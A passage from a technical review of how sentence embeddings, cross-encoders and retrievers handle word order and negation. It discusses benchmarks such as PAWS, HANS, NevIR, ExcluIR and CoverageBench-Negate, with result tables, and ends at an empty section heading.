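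*Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2024) reports human ratings for 2,800 new sentence pairs that systematically vary how words are combined. Transformers matched these ratings poorly. A model that combined word vectors with an explicit analysis of each sentence's structure matched them substantially better, because specific changes in structure affected its scores much as they affected the human ratings.

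### Idioms and sentence length

Shared wording affects cosine similarity even without negation. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds, from idioms such as "eager beaver" to literal phrases such as "research project". They placed each compound in three natural sentences and then replaced it with other phrases. In "John Paul II was an effective front man for the catholic church", one replacement for "front man" is "representative", which keeps the meaning. Another is "battlefront serviceman", chosen at random from phrases of similar frequency.

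Only the compound changes, so longer sentences keep a larger share of their words. The English sentences average 23.4 words, and more than 91% of the words stay the same. If an embedding were an average of orthogonal word vectors, replacing two of 23 words with unrelated ones would give a cosine of 21/23, or 0.91. In a five-word sentence, the same replacement would give 0.60.

He and colleagues measured the rank correlation between sentence length and cosine for nine models. The table gives the English results for five of them.

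| Model | Synonym replaces the compound | Random phrase replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| BERT large | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

All the correlations are positive, and they are highest for the static vectors, as expected from the arithmetic. The correlations are lower for synonyms, which makes sense because a good synonym moves the average only slightly, so a long sentence has less of an effect to dilute. The transformers show a weaker version of the same pattern, even though their word vectors can adjust to the rest of the sentence.

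The correlation with length may be reasonable, since changing one phrase in a long sentence leaves more of the meaning intact than changing one in a short sentence. It is more troubling that random replacements, which mostly produce nonsense, still gave high cosines. He and colleagues conclude that lexical overlap seems to dominate in every type of model they tested. However, they used length as a stand-in for overlap, and longer sentences may differ from shorter ones in other ways that raise the cosine.

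## Experiments on word order

Reordering a sentence's words leaves its lexical overlap with the original at 1 but can reverse its meaning. For example, "The soup is hot, not cold" and "The soup is cold, not hot" contain the same six words but contradict each other. "Not" affects only part of a sentence, and English relies on word order to show which part. An encoder that captures which words occur, but not their order, can represent that a sentence contains a negation but not what it negates.

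### Why averages ignore word order

Averaging fixed word vectors gives the two soup sentences identical embeddings, with a cosine of exactly 1, because a sum is the same in any order. This property is called permutation invariance, and better word vectors would not change it. A different similarity formula or a classifier trained on the embeddings could not tell the sentences apart either, because their vectors are identical.

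*Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (Singh and Agarwal, 2026) compares averaging word vectors with a method that keeps word order. The method draws a path through the word vectors in sentence order and records, for each pair of coordinates, how far the path moved along one before it moved along the other. A path that goes one step right and then one step up scores 1 for "right before up" and 0 for "up before right". A path that goes up first gets the opposite scores, although it ends at the same point. In the paper's tests with this method, the more a sentence's words were scrambled, the farther its embedding was from the original, while the average did not change. However, these embeddings reflect wording more than meaning, so sensitivity to word order alone does not make an encoder good at judging similarity.

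Transformers such as BERT get information about word order from position vectors, which they add to the tokens' starting vectors. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that these models have no other source of order information. With position vectors, "not" can affect "cold" differently from "hot", and the difference can remain after averaging.

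### Comparison sentences

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, tested whether InferSent, a recurrent encoder trained on the Stanford NLI dataset, captures differences in word order. InferSent embeds two sentences separately, and a classifier uses both embeddings to choose an NLI label. The team generated three types of sentence pair, with 14,670 pairs of each type. For each type, the table shows a second sentence that can follow "The woman is more cheerful than the man", and the share of pairs that each system labelled correctly.

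| Type | Entailed | Contradicted | Averaged GloVe | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50% | 50% |
| More and less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 30% | 50% |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 49% | 45% |

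A classifier using averaged vectors cannot score above 50% here, because the entailed and contradicted sentences in each row have the same words. It must give both the same label, and at most one can be right. It scored 30% on the "more and less" pairs, so it labelled about 40% of them neutral. InferSent can represent word order but did little better.

InferSent erred systematically, mostly labelling pairs with identical words as entailment. If the sentences differed by "not", or by "less" in place of "more", it tended to choose contradiction, whatever the order of the other words. Dasgupta and colleagues found that these rules work fairly well on InferSent's training data. Contradictions make up a third of all training pairs but only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the highest word overlap. Among the 10,000 pairs with the highest overlap, 60% of those with a negation are contradictions and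 7.5% are entailments.

InferSent placed the synonym version closer than the negated version in 91% of the rabbit triplets, but it could have done this by treating any added "not" as a contradiction. That rule fails on "The man is not more cheerful than the woman", which follows from the original sentence. SemAntoNeg is harder because its right answers combine "not" with an antonym, but it doesn't test whether a model can work out which word "not" applies to. In "I'm not innocent", for example, there is only one adjective it could apply to.

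The team then trained InferSent from scratch on its usual data plus 40,000 comparison pairs. Its accuracy rose from 45% to more than 99% on new comparisons and stayed at 85% on the original task. A fixed-length embedding can therefore hold the information needed to tell these sentences apart. The new comparisons followed the same templates as the training pairs, so the result shows that InferSent can apply the patterns to new combinations of words but doesn't establish that it can handle word order in general.

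Researchers often test whether an encoder is sensitive to word order by checking whether it beats averaged word vectors. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the project, argues that this is not enough. Averaging also loses some information about which words occurred, so an encoder could score higher by keeping more of that information while still ignoring order.

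### PAWS

People rarely write two sentences with the same words and different meanings, so ordinary paraphrase data contain few such pairs. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found only about 1,000 pairs with identical words among 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, and 80% of those were paraphrases. These data therefore give a model few examples from which to learn that "flights from New York to Florida" differs in meaning from "flights from Florida to New York".

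Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 108,463 pairs to correct this. Software swapped words or names of the same type, using a language model to keep the sentences natural. To get more paraphrases, it also translated sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair. In one pair, car parts are "interchangeable" but "not similar" in the first sentence, and "similar" but "not interchangeable" in the second.

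The table gives accuracy for three models. On the Quora pairs, "before" means training on ordinary Quora data alone, and "after" means training on that data plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs. For the Wikipedia pairs, the models trained on 49,401 such pairs.

| Model | Method of comparison | Quora, before | Quora, after | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | cosine of two embeddings | 29.0% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
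| BiLSTM, a recurrent network | cosine of two embeddings | 34.8% | 57.6% | 71.1% |
| BERT | reads both sentences together | 33.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% |

Only 31% of the Quora pairs are paraphrases, so the scores before PAWS training are close to what a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. A model that called no pair a paraphrase would score about 69%, more than the BiLSTM reached even after training. On the Wikipedia pairs, such a model would score about 56%, the same as the bag-of-words model. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the new examples, even though it also used pairs of adjacent words.

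The BiLSTM's 71% on Wikipedia is clearly better than this baseline. Training it first on 656,000 automatically labeled pairs raised this to 81%. The cosine between two separately computed embeddings can thus reflect word order if the training data require it. BERT's lead has at least two possible causes: it compares the sentences directly, and it had extensive pretraining. Learning about word order did not lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora questions, which stayed at 90.5%.

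### HANS and the overlap shortcut

Even a model that reads both sentences together may rely on shared words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested NLI classifiers on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first. The first sentence entails the second in half the pairs, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". It does not in the other half, which includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

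The four classifiers, including BERT, had been trained on MNLI, a large NLI dataset that covers several genres. They labelled nearly all the entailments correctly but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online were right 76% of the time and almost equally accurate on both halves, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain the classifiers' one-sided errors.

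The training data again encourage the shortcut. MNLI has 2,158 examples in which the second sentence uses only words from the first and is entailed by it, and 261 in which it uses only those words but is not entailed. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle these 133 by treating a missing "not" as an exception, without learning anything about word order.

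McCoy and colleagues retrained the classifiers with 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% the size of MNLI. The classifiers then did very well on HANS, except that the one without access to word order still failed on examples that required it. BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

Some of this improvement was narrow. In one test, none of the passive sentences in the added examples entailed the second sentence. BERT then scored 0% on passives that did, probably because it had learned to reject all passives. However, the full set of added examples also helped BERT with short comparison sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues, whose construction and vocabulary do not appear in HANS.

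### The dispute over shuffled text

PAWS and HANS consist of sentences in which word order decides the answer. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested how much order matters on ordinary tasks. They pretrained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on text with the words of every sentence randomly reordered, then trained it further on each task with normal sentences. On average, it scored only 3.3 points lower than a version pretrained on normal text. They concluded that statistics about which words occur together explain most of the benefit of pretraining.

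In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the test sentences instead. According to Sinha and colleagues, this had little effect on many tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Performance fell more on some tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Ravishankar and colleagues further tested the models from the 2021 study. The table combines results from the two papers. The last column is for a model pretrained on normal text but without position vectors.

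| Test | Normal text | Shuffled text | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| PAWS, Wikipedia pairs | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| COPA (plausible causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Which of two words came first | 80.4 | 71.8 | 50.2 |

In the last test, a simple classifier used the vectors of two words from a normal sentence to decide which word came first. With vectors from the model pretrained on shuffled text, it did much better than guessing, so the model had learned something about order. Ravishankar and colleagues trace part of this to the shuffling procedure. It moved whole words before the software split them into tokens, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, some words also often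 stayed next to their original neighbours by chance.

The losses were larger on WinoGrande and ReCoRD, whose makers had filtered out examples that a model could solve from word associations. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", both names fit equally well with the other words, and only their positions show who was explaining. Sinha and colleagues had already found a large loss on a grammar test that involved no further training. The normal model chose correctly between the singular and plural forms of a verb 91% of the time, and the shuffled model did so 59% of the time. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also reports that grammatical relations are considerably harder to recover from the shuffled model.

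### How both sides can be right

In most sentences, a reader can guess much of what the word order conveys from the words alone. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, give the example of "chef", "chopped" and "onion", from which anyone would guess that the chef did the chopping. Word order becomes essential only in unusual sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef".

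Researchers trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the vectors from each layer of BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary sentences, the classifiers did well from the first layer onwards. When a noun had an unexpected role, they did badly on the early layers, where word meaning dominated, and well only on later ones. The classifiers could also tell the two roles apart when the researchers swapped subject and object, although both sentences had the same words. Moving words by up to two places reduced accuracy on the unexpected cases to near chance, so information about a word's approximate position was not enough.

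Averaging over ordinary sentences hides this ability because expected roles are much more common. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) supports this explanation. Shuffling the input reduced performance on nearly all GLUE tasks, but performance fell little or not at all when a language model first inferred a likely order from the shuffled words. Many tasks therefore need word order, but a model can often reconstruct it.

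The studies also differ in when they change word order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled only the pretraining text, so their models could still learn about order from the normal sentences used for each task. When they shuffled those sentences too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks. A model may also represent order without using it for a particular decision. For example, the version of BERT that scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects in HANS does well on tests that require telling subjects from objects.

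When a sentence contains negation, its words often don't determine its meaning unless their order is known. The words "hot", "cold" and "not" don't show which adjective "not" applies to, and both soup sentences are plausible. Good results on shuffled GLUE tasks are therefore weak evidence that an encoder can process negation without word order.

### How far shuffling moves an embedding

Most of these studies measure the accuracy of classifiers, many of which read two sentences together. Others, including InferSent and the two cosine models in the PAWS study, embed each sentence separately. The cosine between the embeddings of a text and its shuffled version is a more direct measure of how word order affects pooled embeddings.

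Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested how word order affects embeddings. They cut texts into blocks of eight words and shuffled the blocks, then repeated the test with smaller blocks, down to single words. As the blocks shrank, the cosine between the averaged token vectors of the original and shuffled texts fell from 0.906 to 0.729 for T5 and from 0.890 to 0.724 for BERT.

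T5's starting vectors, which do not depend on context, stayed near 0.90 throughout. An average of the same vectors would have stayed at 1, so the shuffled texts probably did not have quite the same tokens as the originals. Cutting long texts to a fixed length could cause this mismatch, which may also have lowered the scores for T5 and BERT. Both models' scores fell by about a further 0.17 between eight-word blocks and single words. This fall is more likely to reflect word order, because the starting vectors show no such fall.

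BERT's drop of 0.17 is larger than it looks because unrelated sentences already have an average cosine of about 0.55 in BERT-base, according to Parupudi's measurements. After correction for this rough baseline, BERT's scores fall from 0.76 to 0.39. GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less in Du and Ma's test, but GPT-2's result may be weak evidence about its sensitivity to word order, since its cosines are close to 1 even for unrelated sentences.

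In a separate test, Du and Ma removed the directions in which T5's vectors vary least. The cosine similarity between fully shuffled text and the original was 0.777 with all 512 dimensions and 0.966 with only the 32 directions of greatest variance. Much of the information about order therefore lies in low-variance directions, and cosine similarity can easily fail to reflect it.

These models had no contrastive training as sentence encoders. A blog post by Jina AI, a company that sells encoders, gives some examples from models that did. With jina-embeddings-v3, "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "the Germany Berlin is capital of" have a cosine of 0.93. The pair also scores 0.93 with bge-base-en-v1.5, which uses a marker token instead of averaging, so averaging alone cannot explain the high score. A high score is reasonable here, since a reader can work out what the scrambled sentence means.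 The score of 0.99 for "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin" is harder to defend, because the flights go in opposite directions.

Jina AI suggests that encoders lose some sensitivity to word order during contrastive training. This is plausible because a batch of unrelated texts rarely contains a reordered copy of the right match, but the post does not compare the same model before and after such training. Jina AI also reports that shuffling changes the embeddings of longer sentences more, with the average cosine falling from 0.947 at three tokens to 0.874 at thirty. At least some of the longer examples also add or drop words, so word order may not be the only cause.

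### Generative language models

Models that generate text can also extract information from text whose words are out of order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave language models written reasoning about competition mathematics problems and had them extract the final answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words were shuffled, but fell to between 1% and 3% when the shuffling also split words into their tokens. This is weak evidence about negation, because the answer to such a problem is a number that the shuffled text may still contain.

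*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' internal vectors to measure how closely two models agree on which sentences are similar. Agreement was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received scrambled versions. Plain lists of words gave 0.21, about the same as scrambled sentences.

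In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did, as one would expect if the vectors mainly reflect which words are present. In deeper layers, paraphrases matched the originals better and scrambled sentences matched them worse. Large language models thus form representations in which structure matters more than exact wording, although these results measure agreement between models, not the cosine between a sentence and its reordered copy.

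## Search tests with negated documents and queries

A high cosine between a document and its negation need not harm search results if the right one still scores higher for a given query. Search tests therefore measure which document ranks first. They also use longer texts than the sentence tests, so the few words that reverse the meaning make up a smaller part of each document.

### How NevIR works

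In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) built a test from 2,556 pairs of documents. Each document is a paragraph of about 115 words, and the two in a pair usually differ by five to ten words. They come from an earlier dataset in which people edited natural paragraphs to change or undo a negation. Online workers wrote two questions for each pair, and only one of the documents answers each question.

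One pair is about nickel coins. Both documents say that steel alloys replaced nickel in the later 20th century. In the first document this happened everywhere "except in the United States and Canada", and in the second it happened "throughout" those countries and elsewhere in the Americas. The first question is "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" The second asks which countries did replace it. A system gets credit for the pair only if it ranks the "except" document first for the first question and the "throughout" document first for the second.

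On NevIR, random ordering would get both questions for a pair of documents right 25% of the time. A system that ignores the negation scores 0%, because it ranks the same document first both times and so gets only one question right. A fixed preference for one document in each pair is therefore enough to produce a low score on NevIR, whereas a low score on SemAntoNeg requires a bias towards wrong answers.

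An encoder can also fail a pair after responding to the negation in the right direction. These invented scores for the nickel pair give an example:

| Question | "Except" document | "Throughout" document |
|---|---|---|
| What countries replaced nickel? | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| What countries did not replace nickel? | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The "throughout" document ranks first both times, so the pair counts as a failure. The "not" in the question reduces its lead from 0.04 to 0.01. The encoder responds to the negation, but too weakly to offset its general tendency to score that document higher.

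### Scores by architecture

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests with nearly the same results and added newer systems. The table gives the share of pairs that some of these systems got right.

| Type | System | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counting | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Bi-encoder | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.1% |
| Bi-encoder | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
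| Bi-encoder | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| One vector per token | ColBERTv1 | 19.8% |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-base | 34.9% |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-3B | 50.6% |
| Cross-encoder | jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | 65.2% |
| List re-ranker | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| List re-ranker | o3-mini | 77.3% |

A list re-ranker is a language model that reads the question and all the candidate documents together, then writes out a ranking of the documents. GritLM was the only bi-encoder of the 16 tested to score above chance.

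TF-IDF's score follows from the test's rules. In pilot rounds, workers tended to copy words from the right document, so Weller and colleagues banned any question word that appeared in only one of the two documents. For the first nickel question, the banned word was "except". The question words therefore match both documents equally well, and TF-IDF nearly always picks the same document for both questions. The remaining 2% comes from partial matches the ban missed, such as "version" and "versions".

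Bi-encoders do badly partly because they compress each document independently of the question. The vector for a document about nickel must represent corrosion, silver, coinage, dates and the exception for two countries, and Weller and colleagues found that the vectors of the two documents in a pair were nearly identical. A cross-encoder can relate the "not" in the question directly to the "except" in the document, and a list re-ranker can also compare "except" in one document with "throughout" in the other.

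ColBERT's design falls between those of bi-encoders and cross-encoders. It keeps a separate vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each question token, and adds up the match scores. In every example that Weller and colleagues inspected, ColBERTv1 matched no question token to a negation word in the document, so negation words could affect the score only by changing the vectors of the words around them.

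Architecture alone does not determine the score, though. RankLlama, a cross-encoder with 7 billion parameters, scored 31.6%, less than GritLM, a bi-encoder of the same size. The Jina cross-encoder has about a tenth as many parameters as MonoT5-3B but scored 15 points higher, and van den Elsen and colleagues suspect it had more or better training data on negation. Size does help within a family. MonoT5's score rose from 27.7% with 61 million parameters to 50.6% with 2.85 billion. The smallest list re-ranker, Qwen2-1.5B, scored only 11.4%.

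### Tests from 2026

*NSFL* (2026) gives NevIR scores for three embedding models, although two of them, BGE-Large-v1.5 and E5-base-v2, date from 2023. The third, LogiCoL-E5-v2, had extra training on queries that combine conditions, such as "A but not B". The paper reports accuracy on single questions as well as on pairs. If ties are negligible, the two figures determine how often each encoder got one question right or none:

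| Encoder | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large-v1.5 | 25.6% | 71.1% | 3.3% |
| E5-base-v2 | 19.1% | 77.1% | 3.8% |
| LogiCoL-E5-v2 | 11.7% | 85.3% | 3.0% |

In most pairs, the encoder ranked the same document first for both questions. When the order did change, the encoder got both questions right four to eight times as often as it got both wrong. Random reactions to the wording would have produced equal numbers of each. These encoders therefore detect something about the negation, as in the invented nickel scores, but it seldom determines which document ranks first. Some older encoders changed the order wrongly more often than correctly. Weller and colleagues found that RocketQA, a bi-encoder from 2021, got both questions wrong in roughly a fifth of cases and both right in less than a tenth.

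A rescoring method in *NSFL* uses this weak signal. It doubles a document's score for the negated question and subtracts its score for the plain one. In the nickel example, the "throughout" document gets 2 × 0.82 − 0.84 = 0.80 for the negated question and the "except" document gets 2 × 0.81 − 0.80 = 0.82, so the "except" document correctly ranks first. The method raised BGE-Large from 25.6% to 50.8% without changing any embedding. A search engine could not apply it directly, because users do not supply the plain version of a negated question, but the result shows how much of the failure comes from the way the scores are used.

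Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, placed the NevIR pairs among other search results. For each question, they collected candidates from about 2,000 passages with three retrievers: an embedding model from the Qwen3 series, a model that learns weights for words, and BM25, a standard word-matching method that gives rare words more weight and adjusts for document length. They combined the three scores, with 70% of the weight on the embedding model, and compared the resulting ranking with three other ways of ranking the same candidates.

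| Ranking method | Both questions right | Right passage in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Combined scores | 10.8% | 33.6% |
| Ranker trained only on the two passages | 21.2% | 28.2% |
| BGE cross-encoder on the top 20 | 43.4% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-14B on the top 20 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

The second method's results show why the order within a pair is not enough to judge a search method. The paired score doubled, but the right passage fell from an average position of 4 to 92, and the other passage in the pair fell to 107. The share of questions with the right passage among the first three results dropped from 86% to 31%.

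The 10.8% is not a score for the Qwen3 embedding alone, and Bian and colleagues warn against comparing their figures directly with published ones. Even so, the BGE cross-encoder's 43.4% is almost the same as the 43.5% that van den Elsen and colleagues measured for it. Qwen3-14B graded each passage separately on a scale from 0 to 4, and for 27% of the questions it gave both passages the same grade, usually a 4. The combined scores then decided the order of the tied passages, and these ties account for most of the remaining errors. So a large language model can still miss the difference between two passages when it reads them one at a time.

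### How far NevIR can be trusted

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) used software to classify the 225 pairs in NevIR's validation set by type of negation. It found 79 with sentential negation (such as "not"), 54 with a negative prefix or suffix, 44 with an implicit negation and 31 with no negation. The models did better on sentential negation than on the other two types. Sentence-T5 had the best scores among the bi-encoders, which fits its results on HEROS and SemAntoNeg and its final stage of training on NLI.

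The human score of 100% comes from three people who each ranked only ten pairs, possibly the same ten, so it is weak evidence about the harder items. Bian and colleagues report a later review of 76 questions in which 19 were ties and four remained unresolved. The reviewer disagreed with the official answer on five of 52 questions with a clear preference. A perfect score may therefore be unattainable, and o3-mini's 77.3% may be closer to the practical limit than it looks. These problems don't explain why the bi-encoders score below chance.

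### Queries that exclude something

In NevIR, the documents differ by a negation. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests queries that name something the user does not want. One query is for a film starring Paul Walker other than the Christmas drama "Noel". The right document is a biography of Walker that lists many of his films, and the wrong one is an article about "Noel".

The test has 3,452 such queries, which ChatGPT drafted and 17 workers checked and corrected. Each item has one query and two documents on different subjects, so random guessing would score 50%. Word matching is at a disadvantage because the query has to name what it excludes. The words "Noel", "Christmas-themed" and "drama", for example, all point to the wrong article. BM25, which relies on word matching, scored 53.5%. ColBERT has a similar problem, since the name in the query strongly matches the excluded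 document while "other than" matches nothing in particular.

Several models took both tests, and their results differ sharply:

| Model | Type | NevIR (chance 25%) | ExcluIR (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | bi-encoder | 8.1% | 69.0% |
| stsb-roberta-large | cross-encoder | 24.9% | 50.3% |
| qnli-electra-base | cross-encoder | 34.1% | 53.9% |
| MonoT5-3B | cross-encoder | 50.6% | 70.7% |

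The bi-encoder comes last on NevIR, but on ExcluIR it beats two of the cross-encoders and nearly matches the third, partly because ExcluIR has no second query to cancel out a fixed preference for one document. An encoder might rank the Walker biography higher because it processed "other than" correctly, or because a query about Walker's films resembles a biography of Walker. Running the same query without the exclusion would help separate these explanations. Truong and colleagues also report that a model with 8.1% on NevIR scored 69.3% on ExcluIR, while one with 18.1% on NevIR scored 46.8% on ExcluIR. Van den Elsen and colleagues report that training on one test mostly doesn't help with the other.

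Zhang and colleagues try to prove that bi-encoders cannot order two similar documents correctly for opposite queries, but the proof's assumptions contradict each other. It assumes that the two document vectors have length 1 and a cosine above about 0.83, which puts them less than 0.59 apart. Any query's cosines with the two documents can then differ by at most 0.59, but the proof also assumes a query whose cosines with them differ by at least 0.83.

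However close two different document vectors of equal length are, some query vectors lie nearer to one and some nearer to the other. The difficulty is training an encoder to put queries on the correct side. Yin, Tang and Du (2026) provide evidence in *CoDeR* that this is possible. With an ordinary encoder, the scores of wanted and excluded ExcluIR documents overlapped heavily. A second bi-encoder, which they trained on opposites, negations and exclusions, largely separated the two groups.

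### Edited documents under an unchanged query

Results from a newer benchmark seem to contradict NevIR. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoverageBench-Negate, a set of 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. The benchmark began with 284 search topics, each with a list of claims that a complete answer should contain. A language model reversed each claim and rewrote the passage that supported it in a document. For example, "the child's WBC [white blood cell] count will return to normal" became "the child's WBC count often remains elevated".

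They then compared the two documents' scores. The table shows how often each retriever scored the original higher, grouped by the share of characters the edit changed.

| Retriever | Under 2% changed | Over 25% changed | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | 56.3% | 55.2% | 52.2% |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25, which matches words, tells the original from its negation much better than the embedding models do. In contrast, word matching came last on NevIR.

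The difference arises because CoverageBench-Negate reuses the original topics unchanged and has no reversed queries. A retriever that always scored the original document higher would get 100% in this comparison and 0% on NevIR. The percentages show that the edits shift BM25's scores in a consistent direction, but not that their meaning causes the shift. It also isn't clear that the original should score higher, since both documents discuss the topic and the benchmark's coverage test counts the edited one as useful evidence for the reversed claim.

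BM25 can produce this result by counting words. For the invented query "When does a child's WBC count return to normal?", the edit lowers the BM25 score because it removes "return" and "normal" from the passage. It would also lower the score for "Why does a child's WBC count not return to normal?", although the edited passage is the better match for that query. Passages that support a claim about a topic probably share words with the query more often than their rewritten versions do, which would explain why BM25 usually scores the original higher. NevIR removes this clue by banning telltale words.

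For the embedding models, a preference near 50% is also ambiguous. The edit may have barely changed the document's vector, or it may have changed the vector in a direction that does not matter for a broad topic, which would be reasonable. The three retrievers also have different sets of pairs (28,952 for BM25 and 47,054 for Qwen3), because a pair counts only if both documents are among a retriever's first 1,000 results.

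The coverage test is more directly relevant to search. Abrishamchian and colleagues added the edited documents to the collection and the reversed claims to the list of claims, then measured the share of claims that the top 20 documents covered. This share fell by 0.145 for BM25 and by about 0.18 for both embedding models. Relative to their starting scores, the losses are much closer, at 21% for BM25 and 23% and 24% for the embedding models. Any retriever would probably lose some coverage, because 20 documents now have to cover more claims.

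The edits are imperfect. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged the reversed claim a genuine contradiction in 90% of them, the other in 78%. They agreed less on whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim. One judged that it had in 88% of pairs, and the other in 58%.

### Finding contradictory evidence in medicine

Users sometimes search for documents that contradict a statement. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find medical abstracts that support or contradict a given statement. They developed it on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts with labels for both relations, using 64 claims that have contradicting evidence. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. The score is 1 if that result always comes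 first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Retrieval method | Filter for negation words | Score on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | no | 0.109 |
| BM25 combined with embeddings | no | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated versions of each query | no | 0.023 |
| Embeddings | yes | 0.766 |
| BM25 | yes | 0.750 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the 0.023 to "semantic collapse", meaning the embeddings do not distinguish a claim from its negation. The other rows suggest a different cause. Without the filter, BM25 also did badly, and adding embeddings improved its results. With the filter, embeddings did slightly better than BM25, but the gap of 0.016 is about the same as the effect of moving the evidence for one of 64 claims from unfound to first place.

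The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 patterns such as "no evidence of", and an NLI model then classifies which of them contradict the claim. These steps start from the first 1,000 abstracts retrieved, nearly a fifth of the collection, so the retriever is unlikely to miss the right one. The method that scored 0.023 also ranked its results with a formula that combined NLI probabilities, and Sahoo and colleagues suspect that this formula ranked relevant contradictions too low. The comparison therefore reflects the steps after retrieval more than the embeddings.

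The final system used BM25 with the filter, partly because it needed less computation to search the 30 million abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical research. In the official evaluation at TREC, an annual series of search competitions, it scored 8.57 out of 100 for contradictions on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best of the 23 entries scored 15.67. Searching a small collection for a sentence with a negation word had worked well, but every team had difficulty finding real disagreement among millions of abstracts.

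## Evidence on whether negation is stored inside the representation

When a question was negated, some encoders' scores in the NevIR search test shifted in the right direction, but too little to change which document ranked first. The embedding may contain almost no information about the negation, or it may contain the information in a form that barely affects the cosine. In the first case the encoder needs new training, while in the second it may only need a different way of comparing its vectors.

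### How the cosine can miss a stored negation

Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and the last is 1 if the sentence affirms something and −1 if it denies it. Suppose also that a sentence and its negation differ only in that coordinate. Each vector has length 10, so their cosine similarity is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. A classifier that used only the last coordinate would still identify every negation.

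A paraphrase in different words might have a vector that differs from the original in ten of the first 99 coordinates but has the same last one. Its cosine with the original is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80. The cosine ranks the negation above the paraphrase, even though the last coordinate fully distinguishes affirmation from denial. Multiplying that coordinate by 10 in every vector reverses the order, because the negation's cosine drops to just below 0 and the paraphrase's rises to 0.90. A factor of about 3.2 makes the two cosines equal. Cao's proposal to re-weight coordinates depends on a signal of this kind.

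In real embeddings, the information is more likely to lie along a direction that combines many coordinates, but the same arithmetic applies. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that the cosine reflects it. A probe can also separate "The soup is hot" from "The soup is not hot" even if the vector records only that "not" occurs somewhere, and not which word it applies to.

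### Fill-in-the-blank tests

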